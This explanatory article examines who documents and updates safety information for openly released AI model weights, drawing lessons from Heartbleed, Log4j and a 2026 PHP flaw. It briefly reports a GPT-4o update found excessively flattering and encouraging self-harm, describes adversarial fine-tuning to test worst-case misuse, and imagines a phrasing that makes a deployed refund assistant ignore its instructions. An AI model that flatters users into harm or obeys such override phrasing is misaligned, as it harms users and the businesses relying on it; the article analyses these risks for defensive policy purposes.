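# Who is responsible for safety documentation when AI model weights are freely released

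## What is released with the weights, and what there is to document

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. People who download such a model can run it on their own computers, change it and pass it on without having to tell the organisation that trained it. This makes it hard to say who should keep a record of what the model can do, where it fails and what flaws have been found since release. The answer is fairly simple for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because one company trains, tests, repairs and sells it. With open weights, those jobs may be split among a laboratory, a hobbyist, a file-hosting site and a business that have never been in contact. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,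 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

### What the developer hands over and what it loses

A language model computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are numbers used in those operations. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes the weights as the values that determine a model's behaviour. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, in a download of only about 65 gigabytes.

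The weights file contains no record of how its numbers were produced. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training text and that the models' knowledge stops at June 2024. The developer already knows such things, while somebody with only the weights could test for them slowly and without certainty.

After release, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, set limits, investigate abuse and cut off a customer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for every downloaded copy.

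The developer also cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove copies people already have. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host. Some control remains over the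 largest models because they are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The NTIA expects a model's size and use to affect how well legal takedown requests work.

The developer also loses the power to repair every copy. It can publish a better version, but users have to fetch it. According to the model card for swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, a Swiss public-sector model, people can ask the developer to delete their personal data, and the developer plans to meet those requests with a filter that removes the data from the model's output. The developer strongly advises users to download the filter every six months and apply it themselves. The card also includes a notice that no filter is available yet.

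### How open weights differ from open-source software

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source". With ordinary open-source software, such as the Linux kernel, anyone can read the source code that people wrote and rebuild the running program from it. Someone who finds a flaw can usually point to the faulty lines and propose new ones. Nobody can point to a faulty line in a model, because its behaviour is spread over billions of numbers that no person wrote.

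The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which it also published, lists what a person needs to fix a defective AI system: the code that prepared the training data, the code that ran the training, the weights, and all the training data that the developer may legally share. Volunteers who checked existing models against the definition passed Pythia and OLMo but failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral for missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both.

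In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that even this standard, which weights alone do not meet, is too weak. He says that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that privacy and copyright law forbid sharing much useful data, especially medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

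A fully open model is released with more than its weights. For Apertus, the research team also published the training code, documentation of the process and the datasets, and intermediate snapshots of the weights, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) acknowledges that fully open models are becoming rarer and still trail open-weight ones in capability. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), on a project to build fully open search agents, makes clear that an organisation with only the weights can train them further but needs the extra material to rebuild the model on a different mixture of data or with a different training objective.

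Outsiders can examine and describe Apertus's training data, whereas for most open-weight models only the developer can. An open model may still lack safety documentation. The Open Source AI Definition contains no safety requirement, and the Open Source Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation".

### Model cards and what they contain now

Safety documentation usually takes the form of a model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They worried that people discovered a model's systematic errors only after it was in service. Commercial face recognition had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and she and others later showed that vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Machine-learning models came with very little documentation,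 unlike electronic components, which came with datasheets.

The proposed card was one to two pages long and had nine sections:

- model details, including the version, the licence and an address for questions
- intended use, and uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people and the conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by those factors
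- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

One of the two worked examples in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was a classifier that scored online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a model card needs updating with every release. But the classifier was a hosted service, so its operator could move users to the new version. If the weights had been public, version 1 would have stayed in circulation, and its users would have needed another way to learn about the flaw. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and they recommend outside audits alongside it.

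Cards for large language models have since grown much longer. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss runs to more than thirty pages. It reports how often the models produce forbidden content, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), how often they invent facts, and how they perform on tests of bias. A long section covers versions that OpenAI never released. The company imitated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. This kind of test is essential for an open-weight model because the harm may come from a version that someone else has modified.

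OpenAI also said it called the document a model card, not a "system card" (its term for the equivalent document on a hosted product), because other people will build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe. Some of them will have to add protections that OpenAI's own products already include. Tse and colleagues want cards to cover hidden reasoning too: whether the model reasons at length before it answers, whether a safety monitor reads all of that reasoning or just the answer, and what risk remains.

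### Writing, updating and passing on

"Documenting a model" covers three duties, and different people may owe them.

The duty to write arises at release. Whoever publishes a model describes its capabilities, its limits, the risks tested and the flaws already known.

The duty to update the documentation arises when somebody learns something new about a model already in use, such as a way to bypass its refusals or an error in the original tests. The duty includes informing the people running the model.

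Someone who changes a model and publishes the result has a duty to pass on the information that came with the original. The new version also needs an account of how the change affected the model.

A developer can write excellent documentation and never update it. Someone who modifies the model and copies the original model card word for word can mislead readers if the old test results no longer hold for the modified version.

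Each duty can be legally required, professionally expected or voluntary, and a document that the law requires from one party may be voluntary for another. A court or regulator can enforce a legal obligation, such as the documentation rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, from which open-source releases are partly exempt. A professional norm rests on what others in the field expect, and the penalty for ignoring it is a loss of reputation or users. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, sets norms of this kind. It states that a model card "SHOULD" cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations, and its only "MUST" is that the card itself have an open licence. A voluntary act goes beyond both law and professional norms. For example, an appendix to OpenAI's card lists the recommendations the company carried out and those it did not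 adopt, and few people would have complained if it had left out the second list.

### One model and five parties

To illustrate the duties, suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, figures that match the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the training takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The developer tests the model, writes a model card and releases the weights under the Apache License 2.0 (2004), a standard open-source licence that OpenAI also chose for gpt-oss.

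The licence gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute the model. The developer also cannot withdraw the files. People who redistribute a changed version must include the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and put "prominent notices" on the files they changed, but they do not have to say what the change did. The model comes "AS IS", and the user is solely responsible for judging whether it is suitable.

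A hobbyist then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. The hobbyist uses 100 million tokens of customer-support conversations, one token for every 150,000 in the original training. Even this small amount can weaken the model's safety training, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets did so unintentionally. Unless the hobbyist repeats the developer's safety tests, nobody knows whether that has happened here.

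A third person compresses the hobbyist's version by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4.25 bits, the precision OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss, it takes up about 37 gigabytes and fits on a single large graphics processor. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss before release, so it could test the version it shipped. But here the developer tested a model two steps removed from the compressed one.

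A platform hosts all three versions. A company then downloads the compressed one and builds it into a customer-service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the filtering, its own test results | The original card and any future version, but no downloaded copy |
| Hobbyist | The added data and the purpose of the fine-tuning | The fine-tuned version and its card |
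| Compressor | The compression method and settings | The compressed version and its card |
| Platform | Download counts, and whatever uploaders declare about a model's origin | What it displays, who gets access, whether a file stays up |
| Company | Its customers, its logs, the complaints it receives | The product's permissions and safeguards, and the choice of model |

*Responsibility follows control* (2026), by Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, proposes that each party be responsible for the decisions it controls. The developer would answer for testing, documentation and release, the platform for what it shows about a model's origin, and the product maker for permissions and logging. The rule works well for writing the documentation, because the developer controls the training and knows the most about it. It helps less with updating the documentation,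 because the person who discovers a flaw may control none of the three cards, and nobody controls all of the copies. The chain has no equivalent of Drupal's security team, which takes private reports, publishes advisories and tells site owners to upgrade.

Suppose that eight months after release the developer learns of a phrasing that reliably makes the model ignore its instructions. The developer amends its card and publishes a corrected version, but the hobbyist has moved on to other projects, and the compressor's card names the hobbyist's model as its source without mentioning the developer. The company's assistant, which can issue refunds, probably still has the flaw. The company would learn of it only by tracing its model back through the compressor and the hobbyist to the developer's page, which it has never had reason to visit. Alternatively, the company might notice odd refunds in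 its logs months before the developer suspects anything, and the licence does not oblige it to tell anyone.

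## OpenSSL and the Heartbleed bug

In April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, had to warn millions of users about a serious flaw. OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and any website whose address begins with "https". Web servers, mail servers, printers and security cameras contained copies of OpenSSL, and the maintainers had no list of who was using it.

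### A missing length check

TLS has an optional "heartbeat" feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message, and the second sends the same message back. The request includes a two-byte field giving the message's length. OpenSSL copied that many bytes into its reply without checking that the message was really that long. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of 65,535, and receive about 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues), the main measurement study of the bug, lists cryptographic keys and login credentials among the data at risk. The fix added a check that discards any request whose stated message length exceeds the real one.

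The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. The bug stayed there for just over two years, although anyone could read the code. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April.

Google patched its own servers on 21 March. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, learned of the bug and patched on 31 March. Google told OpenSSL's core team on 1 April, so at least two companies that depended on OpenSSL had protected themselves before its maintainers knew about the bug. Several Linux distributors got less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper got none.

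The maintainers released a fixed version, 1.0.1g, on 7 April. In a one-paragraph advisory published with it, OpenSSL (2014) listed the affected versions, stated how much memory an attacker could read, and told users to upgrade or, if they could not, to rebuild the library with the heartbeat turned off.

Estimates of how widespread the bug was vary by source and date. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found the heartbeat switched on at 17.5% of sites using encryption, which accounted for about half a million certificates. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at disclosure. The range is wide because many sites patched before anyone could test them. At least 44 of the top 100 sites had been vulnerable, including Google, Yahoo and Netflix. Two days after disclosure, about 2.0 million HTTPS servers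 across the internet were still vulnerable.

All of the top 100 sites had patched by then. Among the top million, the share of HTTPS sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, with most of the drop in the first two weeks. Patching also could not secure keys that an attacker might already have taken. Only about 10% of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

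Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers contacted the operators of the about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They did this in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been notified with those who had not. Notification increased patching by 47%. Although Heartbleed had been in the news around the world, many operators acted only after someone wrote to them about their own machines.

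### Who maintained OpenSSL

OpenSSL had one full-time employee in 2014. Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that handled its money, thought it needed at least half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Marquess told LinuxInsider that the developers were mostly volunteers with full-time day jobs, and that donations over the previous year had come to less than $2,000.

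The foundation also sold consulting and support. Its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year, according to an essay by Marquess quoted at length in *economics of free software* (Yodaiken, 2014). According to another part of the essay, reprinted by Zeus News, the foundation lacked developers as well as money. It charged $250 an hour and held about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on, because none of the few qualified developers was free. Training more would have taken time even if the money had arrived at once.

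About two hundred donations came in after the disclosure, mostly from individuals, and ITPro put the total at $9,000. Marquess criticized the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily and, he said, "take it for granted" (quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *Who pays free crypto developers?*).

### Why no user could demand a fix

OpenSSL was licensed "as is", like nearly all open-source software. When a business sells something, the law in many countries implies certain promises, such as that the product works and suits its purpose. An "as is" clause disclaims those promises. The licence also excluded liability for damage, so a company that lost customer passwords through Heartbleed was unlikely to recover any money from the volunteers who wrote the code.

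An open-source licence gives permission to use and copy existing software but does not commit anyone to future work. Even without the disclaimer, the licence would not have obliged anyone to repair bugs, publish advisories or write documentation. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, wrote in 2026 that his project has no legal obligation to fix flaws, but that some of the team sell support for curl and do owe those customers secure releases. The Apache License 2.0, which OpenSSL adopted with version 3.0, allows for this arrangement by letting anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty on their own behalf.

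There is a good case for the liability disclaimer in OpenSSL's licence, because volunteers who could be sued over every free copy would probably stop publishing. The disclaimer is harder to justify to people who never saw the licence, such as the visitors whose passwords were in a vulnerable server's memory. They had no agreement with OpenSSL and no say in whether the website paid for support. The EU has since placed some duties on companies that build open-source components into products, and lighter ones on organisations that look after open-source projects.

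### Money and procedure after 2014

Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected open-source projects. SDxCentral (2014) counted thirteen technology vendors behind it and reported that Nokia's network business had separately made the largest single contribution in OpenSSL's history. The Linux Foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, said the initiative's money came without conditions, according to IT World Canada. The initiative paid two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and also paid for a security audit. OpenSSL (2023) was grateful but had always regarded this funding as a stopgap. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to rely on it to hire people.

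The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) succeeded the Initiative. OpenSSF (2025) reported awarding $663,000 to technical projects that year, a small sum for the whole open-source world. A related programme, Alpha-Omega, paid for a later OpenSSL audit. OpenSSL Foundation (2024) thanked Bloomberg, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz among its sponsors.

OpenSSL's steadier income now comes from support contracts, which have been its main source of money since 2020. By 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time consultants. Companies buy them for technical help, fixes to old versions or help with a US government security certification. OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the project's commercial arm, reported that in 2025 it had 21 staff, came close to breaking even and had no revenue except from support contracts. According to OpenSSL's published contributor statistics, the Corporation and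 the Foundation together made 49.9% of the commits (recorded sets of code changes) in 2025, other companies made 29.5% and individuals made 20.6%. Individuals did only 2.2% of the reviewing, so people backed by an employer now do almost all of it.

OpenSSL also wrote down how it would handle the next serious flaw. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Details Internal Handling of Security Issues* describes the first policy, which came out a few months after Heartbleed and had three severity levels. A year later the project found that "High" covered too much and added a fourth, as it explained in OpenSSL's *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015). The levels determine how quickly a fix appears and who hears about it first. In OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, as it stood in October 2026, they work like this:

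| Severity | Typical flaw | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker can easily steal private keys or large amounts of server memory | Private; new release of every supported version as soon as possible |
| High | A less exploitable flaw, or one in a less common configuration | Private, ideally for no more than a month; new release of every supported version |
| Moderate | An attacker can crash the software but do no more | Private until the next scheduled release |
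| Low | The flaw affects only the command-line tool, or needs several unlikely conditions | Fixed in public; weekly summary by email |

Heartbleed would have been rated Critical under OpenSSL's present security policy. About a week before a security release, OpenSSL announces the release's date and severity to everyone on a mailing list. For anything above Low, it usually sends details and patches a week earlier still to the makers of operating systems, and sometimes to projects derived from OpenSSL or to paying customers. It may stop giving advance notice to an organisation that leaks. It tells operating-system makers first because many sites run a vendor's copy of OpenSSL, and the quickest way to protect them is through that vendor. Under this policy, Ubuntu would probably have learned about Heartbleed before attackers did, rather than at the same moment.

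Each flaw also has a permanent entry. One in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, for a memory error published on 9 June 2026, lists Frank Buss as the finder and Viktor Dukhovni as the developer of the fix. It also gives the affected range for seven version lines, some of which OpenSSL no longer supports for the general public. To give these ranges, someone had to work out when the error entered each line.

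### Reports written with AI

Receiving and documenting vulnerability reports has become much more work since AI systems became good at finding flaws. OpenSSL's January 2026 release fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the AI system of the security company AISLE. According to the company's account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), the same system was credited with finding 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities assigned identifiers in 2025. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, praised the quality of the reports. But different teams with similar tools also find the same flaws. AISLE reported one on 6 January 2026, and Anthropic reported it again 63 days later.

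The Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle them, said the rate had reached five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

The curl project has published the fullest account of the change. Its maintainers stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 because so many were AI-generated junk. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the junk then largely disappeared and good reports replaced it, at about twice the 2025 rate. Around 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the junk began. Later in the year curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each, somebody has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the flaw appeared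 and write an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this and worried about his colleagues' health.

In November 2026, curl's maintainers received one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scan they had asked for. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong, with a suggested patch that would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, its total for nearly three decades was 188.

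Maintainers have responded by narrowing what they promise. Curl refused vulnerability reports throughout July. Since 26 October it has handled Low and Medium flaws in public, which lets more people help but also gives attackers more time to study unrepaired code. Stenberg acknowledges this drawback and sees no way to avoid it. OpenSSL moved in the same direction. *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026) records a June change that asked for one issue per email and kept most Low flaws private until release. By October the policy was to fix them in public. Curl has never had a disaster like Heartbleed, and Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects whose disasters brought them money for full-time engineers.

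### How far the comparison with open models goes

Most large weight releases come from developers with more money than OpenSSL had. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba can afford a team to receive reports and keep a model card current, so a shortage of people is not much of an excuse if one of them neglects this work. Hobbyists and people who compress released models are more like the OpenSSL volunteers of 2014, except that most have no foundation, no customers and no plan to stay involved.

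OpenSSL's clearest advantage over AI models was that it was easier to repair. The fix was a small check that left the rest of the library unchanged, and Linux distributors could add it to their own packages. A model developer can publish corrected weights, but this does not fix copies already fine-tuned from the old ones. A hobbyist who made such a copy would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result again. Flaws can also begin in a modified copy. In 2008 Debian, a Linux distributor, had to fix a bug in its own OpenSSL package that made encryption keys easy to guess. Debian was still maintaining the package and could warn its users, but a hobbyist who has stopped maintaining a model will not warn anyone.

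Vulnerable copies of OpenSSL were also easier to find than copies of a released model. The Heartbleed researchers could send a harmless message to a server on the internet and see from the reply whether it had the bug. Their scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of cases, but it was accurate enough to find people to notify. There is no such test for a model inside a company's customer-service assistant, and outsiders may not be able to tell which model it is, let alone which version.

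Much of what OpenSSL did after 2014 required no control over users' copies of the software. An address for reports, published severity levels, dated advisories and an announcement list would also work for model weights, and a company that can train a large model can pay for them. Curl's experience suggests that the company should budget for many reports. OpenSSL's maintainers took on this continuing role while their licence still said "as is", so a model developer's licence does not prevent it from doing the same. However, an announcement list reaches only people who know to subscribe, and the company with the refund assistant does not know whose model it is running.

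## Log4j and the users who did not know they had it

A flaw published in December 2021 let attackers take over machines running Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Companies around the world had to find out whether they were running it. Many had it without having chosen it, because a supplier, or a supplier's supplier, had built it into something they used.

### How Log4Shell worked

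Log4j keeps a program's log, a running record of events such as logins, page requests and errors. A feature added in 2013 also made it act on certain text in the messages it recorded. If a message contained an internet address in a particular format, Log4j would contact that address, and the reply could make the program load and run code from there.

Strangers can often put text into a log. A login page that records failed attempts will log whatever a visitor types as a username, so an attacker could type the specially formatted address there and make the server run their code. On Minecraft servers, typing it into the game's chat was enough. The flaw became known as Log4Shell.

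An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j. Alibaba did not tell China's industry ministry until 19 days later, according to CBS News, and China reportedly penalised the company for the delay. Instructions for the attack were public by 9 December. The maintainers released a fix almost at once, but it was incomplete, and they needed three more releases before the end of the month. Volkan Yazıcı, one of the maintainers, wrote on Twitter that the team disliked the feature that contained the flaw and had kept it only so that older programs would keep working.

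### Why the copies were hard to find

Replacing a vulnerable copy of Log4j was usually simple, but finding it was harder. Suppose a company writes an invoicing program that uses a library to produce reports. The report library uses another library to read spreadsheets, and the spreadsheet library uses Log4j version 2.14.1. The company's programmers list only the report library in their build file. The build tool reads that library's own list of dependencies, then the spreadsheet library's, and downloads everything it finds. The finished program therefore includes Log4j, although nobody at the company listed it.

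When the repaired version, 2.17.1, comes out, the spreadsheet library's maintainers have to adopt it and publish a release. The report library's maintainers then have to adopt that release, the company has to rebuild its program, and every customer has to install the update. One maintainer who has lost interest can delay the fix for everyone later in the chain. Google (2021) explained that Java projects usually name an exact version of each library, so they do not get fixes automatically. JavaScript projects more often accept any recent version and get a fix at the next build, though they can also get new faults this way.

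As a shortcut, the company's programmers could add a line to their own build file specifying Log4j 2.17.1, because Java build tools use the version named nearest the top of the dependency chain. This takes a minute if they know the program contains Log4j. A hospital that bought the finished program cannot do this, and searching its disks for "log4j" may find nothing if the supplier packed the library inside a larger file.

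Google measured the problem in Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages. It first counted 35,863 affected packages, more than 8% of the total, but that included users of a companion library that turned out to be safe. The corrected figure was just over 17,000, or about 4%, compared with less than 0.1% for the median security advisory. Only about 7,000 packages in the first count used Log4j directly. Most of the packages in that count had it five levels down in their dependencies, and some had it nine levels down.

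By 19 December, a quarter of the affected packages had a fixed version. Google expected the rest to take years, because maintainers had fixed fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws.

The later figures come mostly from companies that sell tools for finding such flaws. Sonatype, which also runs Maven Central and so can count downloads directly, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025, roughly 40 million, were still of versions vulnerable to Log4Shell. Automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, so the download count does not show how many programs are vulnerable. In late 2023, Veracode examined about 38,000 applications that used Log4j and found a version vulnerable to Log4Shell in 2.8% of them. A much larger share, 32%, used the older 1.2 series, which the maintainers had stopped supporting in 2015.

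### The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the US government's account of the response. The Department of Homeland Security created the Board in February 2022 to study major security incidents, with members from government and industry. The Board consulted about 80 organisations and individuals, according to ASIS's *The Long Tail of Log4j*.

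One interviewee told the Board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend" (quoted in Lanterman, 2022). One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. The few organisations that already kept good inventories of their software coped best.

The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. The evidence was thin, because victims often had no duty to report an attack and no central body collected the data. The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

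The volunteers who maintained Log4j had an established process for handling reports and followed it, and the Board did not blame them. But they lacked the money and security training to examine a risky feature when a contributor proposed it in 2013, and the Board thought a review by someone with that training might have caught the problem. Its recommendations therefore included more investment in open-source security by the companies and governments that depend on the software, as well as better inventories and tools for making them.

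### What a software bill of materials can tell a buyer

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The NTIA set out its minimum contents in July 2021, five months before Log4Shell. The list must give each component's supplier, name, version and any other identifiers, and show which component includes it. It must also give the list's author and date. In the invoicing example, one entry would give the Apache Software Foundation as supplier, log4j-core as the name and 2.14.1 as the version, and show that the spreadsheet library includes it. A hospital with such lists for all its software could search them in minutes.

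The company that builds the software is best placed to list its components, because its build tool has a record of what it downloaded. Other people can scan the finished product, but they may miss components whose names or files have changed.

Even an accurate list has gaps. It does not show whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so suppliers sometimes issue a separate statement saying whether a product is affected. It also goes out of date with the next release. The NTIA's minimum required only the top-level components, with enough detail to trace the others. The invoicing company could have met it by listing only the report library, and the hospital would have had to trace the rest itself. The Review Board found in 2022 that inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a shortage of software to read the lists also limited their use. In a 2025 draft, CISA, the US cybersecurity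 agency, asked for fuller coverage and for a cryptographic hash of each component, a short fingerprint computed from the file.

In a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, 47% produced or used software bills of materials in 2021. The Foundation hosts one of the two main formats for these lists and has an interest in their success, and the survey did not check whether the lists were complete. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the common rules that required software suppliers to vouch for their security practices, and left agencies to decide whether to ask for a bill of materials. The EU, by contrast, will require product makers to draw one up.

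### Extending the list to models

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX added fields for machine-learning models in 2023 and SPDX did so in 2024. The fields that matter most for safety are these:

| Subject | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Description of how the model is used, and its domain | Intended users and use cases |
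| Known limits | Free text | Free-text list of technical limitations |
| Test results | Metrics and decision thresholds | Performance metrics, which can be split by group |
| Risk | One grade: low, medium, high or serious | Ethical risks and harms to groups, each with a mitigation |
| Action without human involvement | Yes, no or no assertion | No dedicated field |
| Training data | Link to a dataset record | Link to or description of datasets |
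| Parent model | "Descendant of" relationship | List of ancestors |
| Known vulnerabilities | Linked security records | List of vulnerabilities and the components they affect |

Much of this repeats a model card in machine-readable form. But the safety fields are optional, and neither format has a dedicated field for jailbreak resistance or for how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. Developers could enter such results as general metrics, but they would probably name and measure them differently, so a buyer's software could not compare them. The single risk grade in SPDX is easy to compare, but it depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in, and the original developer's "low" may be wrong for a fine-tuned copy.

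Government guidance has so far mostly encouraged these lists rather than required them. In June 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a shared vision for AI bills of materials, which would cover models and datasets as well as ordinary code. A company following it would at least have a reason to ask its supplier where a model came from.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, also had an emergency in October 2026. Its developers had about ten weeks to prepare in private, compared with about two for the Log4j maintainers.

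PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a request reaching this limit at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data in memory, which PHP later treated as complete. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. A developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix risked breaking something, the security team worked by consensus, and the work stalled repeatedly over months, a delay the Foundation called "a structural failure".

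On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. The eventual fix changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). PHP had one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the same number as OpenSSL had in 2014, though contractors and volunteers also worked on PHP's security.

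PHP's developers planned to publish the fix on Thursday 22 October. Before then, they worked with the largest web hosts to get patches in place (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). This protected many website owners who did not know they were using PHP. But on 20 October the flaws' identifying numbers and screenshots of an attack tool, PHP2Shell, spread online, and the developers brought the release forward by a day.

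The leaked accounts described the danger correctly but often gave the wrong advice. They most often recommended switching off a setting that tracks file uploads, but Daubois says doing so helped only with a second, related flaw. PHP's own advisory recommended removing the memory limit as the first stopgap. Daubois found this advice in none of the unofficial write-ups, perhaps because removing a limit sounds risky. For a day, site owners lacked the instructions they needed from people who had seen the code.

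Many also had to find out whether the warning applied to them. The first step in *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, an alert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was to identify every system running PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed.

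Organisations that could not update quickly took systems offline. In Britain, 32 government services were down and four were partly unavailable, mainly as a precaution, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). The French interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance. The Wikimedia Foundation also shut down some systems until it could patch them, and some readers temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia, according to Alion's *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (2026).

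Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher also saw 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack, but there were no confirmed attacks on real organisations. Confirmed attacks soon followed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers.

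It is hard to say how much damage the precautions prevented. Whittaker thinks the private preparation probably saved many servers, but also that the flaws were hard to exploit and the internet was lucky. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. Shutting down was reasonable for a council website that could be back within a day, but would have been much more damaging for a hospital or a bank.

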